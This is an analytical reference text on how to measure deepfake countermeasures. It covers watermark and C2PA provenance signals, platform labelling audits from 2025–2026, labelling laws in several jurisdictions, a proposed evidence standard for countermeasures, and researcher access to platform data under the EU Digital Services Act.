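An invisible watermark is a pattern of changes to pixels or sound that are so small people can hardly notice them. A detector looks for the pattern. The watermark usually holds little information, often just an identifier that leads to a fuller record elsewhere. Because the pattern is in the picture itself, it can survive a screenshot, which discards metadata. A platform can then use the identifier to find the signed record that the screenshot lost.

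A watermark detector makes errors, so the value of a match depends on how often it flags files that don't have the watermark. Suppose a platform checks a million images, 20,000 of which come from a generator that adds the watermark, and the detector finds 95% of those. If it also flags 0.1% of the other images, it makes 19,000 correct flags and 980 false ones, so 95% of its flags are correct. If it flags 1% of the other images, the false flags rise to 9,800 and only 66% of its flags are correct.

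Young and colleagues cite methods that remove watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality. They also warn of "reversal" attacks, which make genuine content look synthetic or synthetic content look genuine. For instance, someone could add an AI generator's watermark to a real photograph of a police beating.

| | Signed metadata | Invisible watermark |
|---|---|---|
| What a successful check shows | The key holder signed these statements | The file probably came from a tool that adds this mark |
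| What it does not show | That the statements are true | That the event did not happen |
| How the signal usually gets lost | Screenshots, re-encoding, most uploads | Heavy editing or a removal tool |
| How someone can fake it | With a stolen key or an insecure camera | By adding the mark to another picture |

### What a missing signal means

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the presence of a C2PA record is evidence, but its absence is not evidence either way. This holds when few files carry a record. Suppose AI made 200 of the 1,000 images in a feed, and 12% of those 200 still carry a signal. Software flags 24 images, and 176 of the other 976 are AI images, so a missing signal only lowers the probability that an image is AI-made from 20% to 18%. If 95% of the AI images carried a signal, only 10 of the 810 unflagged images, about 1%, would be AI images.

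Provenance signals could cover 95% of AI images and none of the AI disinformation, because a deceiver has a good reason to use a generator that adds no signal or to take a screenshot of the image before posting it. Few genuine photographs carry a camera's signature, so a missing signature is no reason to call a photograph fake.

### A chain of shares

A signal helps a viewer only if the AI content carries one, the signal survives the upload, the platform displays it, the viewer notices it and the viewer reads it correctly. Each of these is a share of the cases that got through the step before, so the evaluator multiplies them. With invented figures for the first four steps,

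40% × 30% × 50% × 20% = 1.2%

If half the viewers who notice the signal read it correctly, it helps in 0.6% of cases. An improvement at any step raises the result in proportion. If every generator added a signal, viewers would notice one in 3% of cases instead of 1.2%. If every viewer noticed the signals that platforms display, they would notice one in 6% of cases.

Companies that publish adoption counts report only on the first step. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) report in *SynthID-Image* that Google had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames. That figure does not show what share of AI images carry a watermark, how many people saw a notice because of one, or whether anyone became less likely to believe a fake. The count can also keep rising while that share falls, if people generate more images.

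A list of C2PA members is even weaker evidence. C2PA has hundreds of members, and Google, Meta and Microsoft sit on its steering committee. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test with one video from OpenAI's Sora that carried Content Credentials. All eight platforms removed the credentials, including those owned by these three companies. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open. One video can't establish how often this happens, but the test shows that a company can belong to C2PA without displaying the signal.

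### How many AI files carry a signal

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig made at least two images with each of 50 popular image generators and searched the files and the providers' documents for machine-readable marks (*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, 2025). They found marks in 19 systems (38%), five of which marked only some images. Eight of the ten systems whose companies ran their own models marked images, compared with 11 of the other 40. Nine systems added a visible mark, and users could remove it in five of them.

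The same three researchers worked on the September 2026 study that found AI labels on 33% of deepfakes on risky subjects. For that study, Rijsbosch and colleagues also made 17 images and videos with ten popular tools, and 15 of them (88%) carried machine-readable signals. At least five of the ten tools, including ChatGPT and Gemini, had already marked their images in the earlier study, and the new test left out most of the small apps that hadn't. The difference between the earlier 38% and the new 88% therefore doesn't show that marking has risen.

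Both studies count tools or files, so an obscure app can count as much as one with a hundred million users. Neither study measured the share of AI posts that carry a signal when people upload them, which the evaluator needs for the chain.

### How many uploads get a label

Whether a signal survives upload is hard to separate from whether the platform displays a label, because the platform can read the signal when the file arrives, add its label and then delete the signal. Most audits therefore measure both together by uploading files known to be AI-made and counting how many are labeled.

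Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, audited the labelling of 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube in October 2025. Only 169 had a label, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own tools. Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI, according to IPTC, a body that sets metadata standards for the news industry. Some images from Meta's AI got a label on Instagram but not on LinkedIn, TikTok or YouTube.

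Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded their 17 files to four platforms on 21 September 2026, from an empty account, and checked for labels 24 hours later. YouTube accepted only the eight videos, so there were 59 uploads in all.

| Audit | What the auditors uploaded | Share that got a label |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 items on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% of images |
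| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files on four platforms | Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41%; 61% overall |

Seven of the 59 uploads came from a tool called Luma and carried only a visible watermark. Platforms labelled two of those anyway. They labelled 34 of the 52 uploads with a machine-readable signal, or 65%. All four platforms labelled every file from Gemini. TikTok labelled neither OpenAI file, although both carried Content Credentials.

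Instagram's rise from 14% to 82% may partly reflect differences between the two audits. Indicator used three companies' tools and 105 images on Instagram, while Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten companies' tools and 17 images and videos. Indicator also found that the result depended on the device used for the upload. The rise is therefore weak evidence that Instagram improved, or that the EU's marking rules, which took effect between the audits, had an effect. To measure the change, an auditor would have to upload the same files from the same kind of device each time, and add files from new tools as a separate group.

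The September team then downloaded its posts where the platforms allowed. Most of the original metadata was gone, but the signals that OpenAI's and Google's own tools look for remained. TikTok consistently attached a new signal recording its own label, while the other platforms mostly did not. If someone saves a labelled video from one of those other platforms and posts it elsewhere, the next platform may find no signal it can read.

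### Labels on posts that people really see

Upload tests use files from people who aren't trying to hide anything. To study other posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for 15 risky subjects, such as "war", "flood" and "politician", and for five terms about AI. Three researchers examined 500 of the 10,722 posts the team kept, including 400 on risky subjects. They found 43 deepfakes among those 400 posts, and 14 of the deepfakes had a label.

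With so few deepfakes, the 95% interval for that 33% runs from about 19% to 47%. The researchers may also have missed the most convincing fakes, because they counted a post only when they saw clear signs of generation or manipulation. Five posts they had not counted carried an AI label. The true figure could be higher or lower, since convincing fakes may be more or less likely than clumsy ones to carry a label.

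The 33% is also a share of posts, not views. The 59 deepfakes with view counts had a median of 160,000 views but an average of 8 million, so a few posts got most of the views. Suppose ten deepfakes include one with 50 million views and nine with 160,000 each. A platform that labels only the nine covers 90% of the posts but less than 3% of the views. An evaluator should report both shares, and count a view as labeled only if it came after the label appeared.

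It also matters when a platform wrongly puts an AI label on a genuine photograph. The review by Gao and colleagues found that only Pinterest and Vimeo let creators appeal such a label.

### Noticing the signal and reading it correctly

In the September study, only 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were visible on the post itself. Viewers had to open a description to find the rest. Research by the UK regulator Ofcom, which IBC reported in 2025, found that 34% of adults had ever seen an AI label.

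Fewer studies have examined how people interpret provenance information. Feng and colleagues showed 595 people in the United States and Britain a mock Twitter feed with nine pictures and videos. Participants rated how much they trusted each item and whether they agreed with a claim about it, on five-point scales. They then rated the same feed again, with an icon on each item that opened its history. For fakes that combined several pictures, agreement with the false claim fell by 0.8 to 0.9 points.

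About half of the participants saw some items whose records were "incomplete" or "invalid". A record can be incomplete because someone edited the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard. Trust in an honest news item fell by 0.53 points when its record was incomplete, and trust in another fell by 1.14 points when its record was invalid.

These are before-after figures, but the researchers also randomly assigned other participants to see the same two items with normal records. Compared with this group, trust fell by 0.48 points more for the incomplete record and 1.13 points more for the invalid one. These differences are close to the before-after figures, so rating the items a second time changed little by itself.

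Some participants judged the picture by the state of its provenance record. One suggested replacing "incomplete credentials" with "unreliable source". Yet participants rated their own understanding of the icon at 4.1 out of 5, so an evaluator can't rely on asking people whether they understood. An invalid record isn't always a good reason to doubt a picture. Feng and colleagues used it to mean tampering, but the Arizona image shows that a genuine file can fail the check because it is old.

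The experiment can't show how many people would notice the icon in an ordinary feed, because participants saw a guide to it first. A couple of them said they would have missed it without the guide. The experiment also tested incomplete and invalid records on only two items each.

Provenance records may produce something like the implied authenticity effect of AI labels. People trusted items with normal records 0.08 points more when other items in the feed had incomplete or invalid records. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, found that the effect of AI labels also extends to false claims, as people who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims that came with unlabelled AI images.

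The measured figures can now replace the invented ones, though none fits exactly.

| Step | Best available figure | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| AI content carries a signal | 15 of 17 test files | Popular tools only |
| Signal survives and the platform displays a label | 65% of test uploads with a signal | The uploaders hid nothing |
| All of the steps above, on real posts | 33% of deepfakes on risky subjects | Includes labels that creators added |
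| Viewer notices | 34% of UK adults had ever seen an AI label | Not a rate per post, and from 2025 |
| Viewer reads it correctly | No direct figure | Known only to fail for some people |

The test files suggest that about 57% (0.88 × 0.65) of AI posts should get a label, but only 33% did. Part of the gap probably comes from people who remove signals or use tools that add none. Multiplying 33% by 34% gives 11% as a rough guess at how often a viewer of a deepfake notices a label. The true rate could be lower, because even people who have seen a label before will miss many, or higher, because labels have become more common since the survey. The experiments on AI labels address the separate question of what viewers then believe or share.

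### The laws and their dates

Four jurisdictions have passed laws that act on different steps of the chain.

| Place | Who must act | Duty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | AI services and platforms | Visible labels and marks in metadata | 1 September 2025 |
| India | AI tools and platforms | Labels and embedded identifiers | 20 February 2026 |
| EU | Makers of AI systems | Machine-readable marks | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
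| EU | People and organisations publishing deepfakes professionally | Visible disclosure | 2 August 2026 |
| California | Makers of large AI systems | Hidden marks, an optional visible mark and a free detection tool | 2 August 2026 |
| California | Large platforms | Detect and display provenance data | 1 January 2027 |
| California | Makers of cameras and recorders | Option to add provenance data | 1 January 2028 |

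The law firm Goodwin's briefing *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains why reports of a delay in the EU can mislead. An amending regulation postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but left the transparency duties in Article 50 in place. Older systems get a later deadline only for machine-readable marks, as Usercentrics, which sells privacy software, also notes. Article 50 does not require platforms to label what users post, but a separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists labelling among the steps the largest platforms can take to reduce risks.

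In October 2025, California's governor signed an amendment that delayed the start of the state's AI Transparency Act from January to August 2026, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). The bill, whose text Sidley reproduces, also adds the platform and camera duties. These cover images, video and audio but not text, and the platform duty applies to platforms with more than two million monthly users, as The National Law Review reports. Platforms will also have to keep provenance data where technically feasible.

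China's earlier rules, which Young and colleagues describe, already required conspicuous labels on AI content that might mislead the public. In India, a 2025 draft would have required labels to cover 10% of an image or of a recording's length, but the final rules dropped this.

Young and colleagues worry that California's duty on platforms could backfire. A platform that must display any provenance data in a standard format may end up displaying unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit. An audit that counted only how often platforms displayed provenance data would record this as progress.

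### Using the dates as an experiment

Because the duties start at different times for different companies, an evaluator can analyse them as a staggered rollout. In the EU, older AI systems had four more months than new ones to start marking their output. If marking rose in December among older systems but not newer ones, the law would be a likely cause. Companies that prepared early would make the effect look smaller, and a company could have launched a product in July to get the extra four months.

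California's platform duty allows a cleaner test because the evaluator can upload the same files before and after the duty begins. In an invented example, platforms above the threshold label 60% of the test files in December 2026 and 84% in March 2027, while smaller platforms go from 30% to 38%. Subtracting the smaller platforms' 8-point rise from the larger platforms' 24-point rise gives an estimated effect of 16 percentage points. Using the same files also removes the influence of the EU's December deadline, which may put signals into more new files weeks before the Californian duty begins.

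Comparing large platforms with small ones has weaknesses, since small platforms may copy large ones or lack the staff to do so. If a platform displays provenance only to people in California, the evaluator can compare what viewers in California and Nevada see on the same post. If the platform displays it everywhere, comparing the two states will show no difference even if the law worked.

Each of these designs needs data from before the start date, and some exists for the EU's marking duty. The 2025 study's list of 50 generators is public, as is the software that checks their images, so anyone can test the same systems again. The upload audits of March and September 2026 could serve as a baseline for California if the auditors kept their files and repeat the procedure.

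Other baseline data are missing or hard to get. Platforms report their moderation decisions to an EU database, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no way to filter it for AI labels on the four platforms they studied. Platforms' research interfaces also leave out AI labels, so the team had to scrape posts. A full baseline would include a sample of posts chosen without regard to labels, with view counts and the date and source of each label. It would also include a survey that showed people a feed, then asked what they noticed and what they thought it meant.

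An evaluator can't easily reconstruct a baseline later. In the September data, posts uploaded years earlier carried AI labels, and platforms may have added some of them long after the upload. Someone who collected December's posts in March could therefore count labels that nobody saw in December and underestimate what the law changed. People surveyed in March also can't reliably report what they noticed in their feeds three months earlier. For the Californian platform duty, the last day to collect a baseline is 31 December 2026.

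## A standard of evidence for countermeasures

Doctors, criminologists and charities had to judge claims of success long before deepfakes existed. Some wrote scales that grade a study by how well its design can show cause and effect.

### Where existing scales rank a before-after comparison

In 1996 a US federal law required the attorney general to give Congress an independent review of crime prevention programmes. That review, *Preventing Crime* (Sherman, Gottfredson and colleagues, 1998), drew on more than 500 evaluations and graded studies from 1 to 5 on its Maryland Scale of Scientific Methods.

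| Level | Design | Explanations it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The programme and the crime rate, measured at one point in time | Crime led to the programme; outside events; chance events inside the group, such as the jailing of a few busy offenders; selection |
| 2 | The crime rate before and after, or a comparison group that nobody has shown to be similar | Outside events; chance events; selection |
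| 3 | Comparable places or groups with and without the programme | Chance events; selection |
| 4 | Several places or groups with and without it, controlling for other factors | Selection |
| 5 | Random assignment | None of these |

An uncontrolled before-after comparison gets a 2. Comparing one Los Angeles school board district with a single neighbouring district, as The Philadelphia Citizen did for Votería, would probably also get a 2.

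What Works Growth, a British evidence centre, uses a stricter version, described in *The Maryland Scientific Methods Scale (SMS)*. A before-after comparison scores 1, or 2 if the analysis adjusts adequately for wider changes over the period. The centre shortlists only studies that could score 3 or more. The UK innovation foundation Nesta also has five levels, which Puttick and Ludlow describe in *Nesta Standards of Evidence*. Surveys before and after a programme belong to level 2, where data can show a change but not that the programme caused it.

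Medical reviewers mostly use GRADE, which rates a whole body of evidence. Schünemann and Higgins list its four ratings (high, moderate, low and very low) and the five grounds for lowering one: risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision and publication bias. Randomised trials start at high and other studies at low. MAGICapp's *How to rate Risk of bias in Observational studies*, a help page for people who write medical guidelines, advises them to consider a rating of "very low" when studies fail to account for other important influences on the outcome. An uncontrolled before-after comparison can rarely account for these, so it would probably be rated very low.

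These scales give similar ratings to before-after stories, but a high grade doesn't guarantee that a study measured the right thing. A randomised trial that shows people only fakes would get a 5 on the Maryland scale, yet it could not reveal whether the countermeasure also made people doubt real news. GRADE comes closer to addressing this problem because a reviewer can mark the trial down as indirect evidence.

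### A standard that depends on the decision

Sherman and colleagues considered counting a programme as effective only after two randomised studies, but decided against it because so few programmes would have qualified that Congress would have learned very little. They settled for two studies at level 3 or above with statistically significant results, backed by most of the remaining evidence. Nesta instead asks for more evidence as a project grows.

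The following standard is this reference's own proposal. It requires stronger evidence for a countermeasure when a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo.

| Decision | Evidence to have first | If the decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Run a cheap pilot that the sponsor can stop | A stated mechanism and a measured baseline | The sponsor loses a little money |
| Scale up | A controlled effect on an outcome chosen in advance, in a test that includes true content | Millions of people may trust accurate news less |
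| Make the measure a legal duty | Field evidence on behaviour, measured coverage, replication and a check for displacement | Everyone pays, and repeal takes years |

A mechanism is a series of steps that someone can check. For example, a sponsor might write that people believe cloned voices because they don't know how good the software is, that a one-minute video will tell them, and that viewers will then call the person back before sending money. If viewers can't recall the advice an hour later, the pilot has failed at the second step, and there is no need to wait for fraud figures. The baseline should include several measurements.

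Before scaling up an intervention, the sponsor should show that the confidence interval for its effect excludes zero and that the best estimate is at least as large as the smallest useful effect. The sponsor should also set a limit on how much the intervention may reduce belief in true items, and show that the reduction is below that limit.

A legal duty needs field evidence because people's survey answers often differ from what they do. It also needs measured coverage because an effect on labelled posts is not evidence of an effect on unlabelled ones. Replication guards against lucky results, but researchers should announce the repeat beforehand. If 20 teams test a useless measure, there is a 9% chance that at least two find a significant benefit, while a single announced repeat has only a 2.5% chance of succeeding by luck. The check for displacement should follow the people the measure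 is meant to protect, because counting only the fakes in the regulated channel misses those that moved to other channels.

A law can also have a purpose other than reducing deception. If legislators want people to know when AI made a picture, the evidence should show that people notice and understand the label. Published research on AI labels consists mostly of surveys and mock feeds, so the labelling laws in China, India, the EU and California would not have met the standard in the third row if judged as measures against deception.

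### Adjusting for cost, true speech and opponents

A sponsor should move up a row when a pilot is expensive or hard to reverse, such as one that requires every newsroom to buy new cameras. It can move down a row when the effect is immediate and has no other plausible cause, as when a platform blocks one exact file. The sponsor should also consider harm to other people, since a label that costs a platform almost nothing can lose an honest creator part of their audience.

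Measures that hide or remove content need to be tested on enough genuine posts to find rare errors. If an evaluator checks n genuine posts and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A detector that makes no errors on 300 genuine posts might therefore still be wrong about 1% of all genuine posts. On a platform with 10 million genuine posts a day, that would be 100,000 wrongly removed posts a day. To rule out an error rate above 0.01%, the evaluator needs to check about 30,000 genuine posts without finding a mistake.

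Opponents adapt, so an effect measured at launch is often the largest the measure will ever have. Suppose a detector catches 80% of fakes in January, and each month a tenth of the deceivers it still catches switch to a tool that it misses. By the following January it catches

0.80 × 0.9¹² ≈ 23%

A sponsor can prepare by paying people to defeat the measure before launch and by repeating the test at fixed intervals with newly collected fakes. These tests matter most for detectors and watermarks, because one person can write a removal tool and thousands can download it. They matter less for a video that teaches people to ring a relative back on a known number, because a better voice clone doesn't defeat that advice.

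### A one-page form for any claim

Anyone who hears that a countermeasure worked can ask the claimant to fill in ten lines.

1. **Outcome.** What changed, and was it exposure, belief, sharing, later behaviour or harm?
2. **Counting rule.** What exactly does the figure count, and did the method stay the same?
3. **Baseline periods.** What were all the earlier readings, including the ones before the bad month?
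4. **Comparison.** Who or what stands in for the same people without the measure?
5. **Other changes.** What else happened at the time that could affect the figure?
6. **Coverage.** What share of the relevant people or content did the measure reach?
7. **Side effects.** What happened to belief in true content, and did the fakes move elsewhere?
8. **Funder.** Who paid for the evaluation, and who gains from a good result?
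9. **All tests run.** What other tests exist, including unpublished and abandoned ones?
10. **Failure.** What result, fixed in advance, would have counted as failure?

The next table shows the form filled in for three claims a press officer could write from published figures. The first is based on the YouTube campaign by Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, the second on the German Instagram experiment, and the third on the upload audits of March and September 2026.

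| | Prebunking: "Our adverts taught people to spot manipulation" | Label: "AI labels cut belief in fakes by 9 points" | Provenance: "Instagram went from labelling 14% of AI uploads to 82%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Naming the technique in a headline | Rating, from 0 to 100, of whether an event took place | Share of test uploads that got a label |
| Counting rule | One question; about 4% of those asked answered it | 877 people rated 12 mock posts each | 105 images in March; 17 images and videos in September |
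| Baseline periods | None | None needed, because groups ran side by side | One reading, in March |
| Comparison | Matched users, not randomised | Randomly chosen AI images without a label | None |
| Other changes | News could affect both groups | None likely inside the experiment | New EU rules; different tools and files |
| Coverage | 18% of the people reached watched 30 seconds | Half the AI images in the label groups; about a third of deepfakes found in real feeds | Popular tools only, and uploaders who hid nothing |
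| Side effects | No neutral headlines, so unknown | More trust in unlabelled posts; labels on true posts untested | Wrong labels on genuine photographs untested |
| Funder | Google's Jigsaw worked on it, and Google owns YouTube | Ask the researchers | Ask both audit teams |
| All tests run | Laboratory trials; later Twitter adverts with no visible change in sharing | An American trial with a smaller effect; another with none on whether people thought images were true | An October 2025 audit; ask Meta for its own |
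| Failure | An effect below h = 0.10, set beforehand; the result was 0.09 | Could be: no fall in belief across all fakes, labelled or not | Could be: a rise of under 10 points when the same files go up again |

The prebunking campaign fell just short of its researchers' own threshold, though the video on false dichotomies met it. That is enough to justify another cheap campaign with that video, this time with a randomised control group and some neutral headlines, but not enough to justify showing the videos to a whole country.

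The claim about labels has the best comparison of the three. A platform could meet the standard for scaling up by repeating the experiment with labels on some true posts, if the effect also holds in a real feed.

Chance can't explain the provenance figures, because even with only 17 files the 95% interval for Instagram's September rate runs from about 57% to 96%. But the September test used different files from the March test, so the claim is a before-after story in which the counting rule also changed. It could be true, and an auditor could check it in a few hours by uploading the March files again.

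### Objections to asking for trials

Critics of this approach say AI changes faster than anyone can test it. A trial of labels on images from 2024 generators is weak evidence about cloned voices that can hold a conversation. A trial is worth the delay only if its result stays useful for long enough, and a small calculation gives the minimum time.

Suppose a warning campaign costs €2 million a year and has an even chance of working. If it works, it prevents €5 million of harm a year. An agency that adopts it untested gains 0.5 × 5 − 2 = €0.5 million a year on average. Alternatively, the agency can spend €300,000 on a two-month trial with half the audience and continue only if the trial finds an effect. The trial finds one 80% of the time if the campaign works and 2.5% of the time if it doesn't, so the average gain after the trial is

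0.5 × 0.8 × (5 − 2) − 0.5 × 0.025 × 2 ≈ €1.2 million a year

Over three years the agency gains about €3.1 million with the trial and €1.5 million without it. The two options break even at about eight months, or at nearly two years if the trial takes a year. So the objection holds when a new kind of fake appears six weeks before a vote, and an agency should then act on the best mechanism it has, but it doesn't hold for a campaign that will run for years.

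An agency can evaluate a countermeasure sooner if it already has baseline data. It could test a fresh random sample of people every month on newly made fakes and new genuine items, whether or not it has a countermeasure planned. When it launches one, it would already have earlier results and a working test. It would also notice if an old lesson had stopped helping.

Within a single election campaign, evaluators can randomise voters or posts, or send a warning to some towns a week before others. These experiments can't measure whether a countermeasure changed the national result, because nobody can rerun the election without it. For that question, the UK government's *Magenta Book Annex A analytical methods for use within an evaluation* describes theory-based methods, which trace whether each step of a mechanism happened and whether something else explains the outcome better. These methods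 can support a conclusion about cause, but none gives a precise effect size. An election commission could use them to show that a fake was spreading, that the commission's warning reached the people sharing it, and that sharing stopped soon afterwards in those groups but continued in others, which is better evidence than an election that passed without trouble.

Some people think it wrong to withhold protection from a control group. According to an Inter-American Development Bank guide to testing crime prevention, people who believe in a new idea call a comparison unethical because they are already sure the idea works. That confidence can be misplaced. Nesta gives the examples of Scared Straight and DARE, two American programmes that were meant to help young people but harmed them. Countermeasures can do harm too, as the experiments on scepticism towards true news showed.

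Staggered rollouts remove much of the moral objection to withholding a measure, because some people must wait anyway and drawing lots is a fair way to choose them. Evaluators can also compare two versions of a measure so that nobody goes without. The objection still holds when the harm is immediate and the remedy is obvious. If a cloned voice is telling voters to go to the wrong polling place, officials should correct it for everyone at once. The same is true of removing fake sexual images of real people.

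Weak evidence doesn't prove failure. Sherman and colleagues listed a programme as one that doesn't work only if at least two level 3 studies showed it to be ineffective and most other evidence agreed. They listed programmes without enough evidence either way as "unknown". The same distinction can apply to a single trial. If the smallest useful effect is a fall in belief of 4.4 points and a trial finds a fall of 1 point, with an interval from −1 to 3, the measure has failed for that purpose. If the trial finds a fall of 3 points, with an interval from −2 to 8, it is still unknown whether the measure has a useful effect.

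A measure whose effect is unknown can still deserve funding. The Carnegie Endowment recommends that governments combine well-researched measures with longer-term bets, such as support for local journalism, and plan to reassess every policy. Under the standard proposed here, most of these bets would start as pilots.

This objection is strongest for provenance, because a missing signal becomes informative only once nearly all files carry one. A small pilot will make provenance look useless even if universal adoption would help, and adoption may never become universal without a law. If so, legislators would have to decide whether to pass that law before anyone could measure the effect of universal adoption.

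Lawmakers can include a sunset clause, which ends a duty on a fixed date unless they vote to renew it. The clause should name the outcome, the body that will measure it and the result that would count as failure, and it should require a baseline from before the start date. But companies may try harder in the year of the review, and once they have paid for new equipment, they may lobby to keep a useless rule because it keeps smaller rivals out. Staggering the start dates across companies would help with measurement, though regulators may struggle to justify treating similar companies differently.

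### Who can check the platforms

Only platforms have the information needed for several lines of the form, such as how many people saw a fake before it was labelled. Outsiders can see less than they used to because X withdrew the free research interface that let academics collect posts in bulk in 2023, and Meta closed its CrowdTangle monitoring tool in 2024. Boutopoulou (2026), the lead author for an expert taskforce on the subject, asks in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* who will be able to establish independently whether new safety measures work. According to Gardener (2026), in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*, the taskforce concluded that researchers in the UK still face significant barriers.

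Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to share data with researchers. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that the European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of covered services in August 2026. All three have until the end of December to comply, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*.

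Researchers can get platform data in two ways. Under Article 40(12), they ask the platform directly for public data. Under Article 40(4), they apply to a national regulator for non-public data, which the regulator can then require the platform to hand over. For most large platforms, the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, makes that decision. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* sets out seven criteria, including independence from commercial interests, adequate data security and a commitment to publish the results free of charge. The research must contribute to understanding systemic risks and to assessing platforms' measures against them, so an evaluation of deepfake labels fits well.

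*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports on a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. According to the talk, when the rules were under discussion, researchers also asked for data on the tests that platforms constantly run on their own features. Only a successful request for such data could fill in the line about all tests run.

In practice, the second route has produced very little. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe their team's application for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, filed on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The request included reported posts and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules. The Irish regulator refused it on 19 February 2026, finding that the team had failed five of the seven criteria. It did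 not even accept their proof that they worked at universities, because some documents were not in one of its official languages. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security officers from the start.

Regulators had received 49 applications for data access from researchers by 19 May, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Bruns wrote on 16 September that they had approved none, though that may have changed since. Rejecting careless applications protects users' private messages, and the first applicants applied before much of the official guidance was available. But a decision takes about 80 working days, so anyone who wants data for an election has to apply at least four months ahead.

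Researchers' access to public data depends heavily on the company. Bruns reported in March 2026 that X had rejected about three quarters of applications while TikTok had approved about three quarters, based on tracking that relies partly on researchers' own reports. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On*, the European Commission has fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, in part for failing to give researchers public data.

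Condom-Tibau and colleagues distinguish three obstacles for outside researchers: they can't change a platform's systems, can't observe them fully, and don't know how those systems produce what users see. Even perfect data access under Article 40 would mainly help researchers observe the systems. They could use the data to study cut-offs and staggered launches, but Article 40 doesn't oblige a platform to randomise anything. A law that makes labels or provenance checks compulsory could fill this gap by requiring the largest platforms to randomise the permitted designs and publish every result.

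The European Commission is now evaluating the whole Digital Services Act and aims to finish by November 2027. *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*, published on 4 December 2026, invites comments until 22 January 2027. The provisions it names for review include complaint handling and codes of conduct but not researchers' access to data, although the Commission invites academics to respond.
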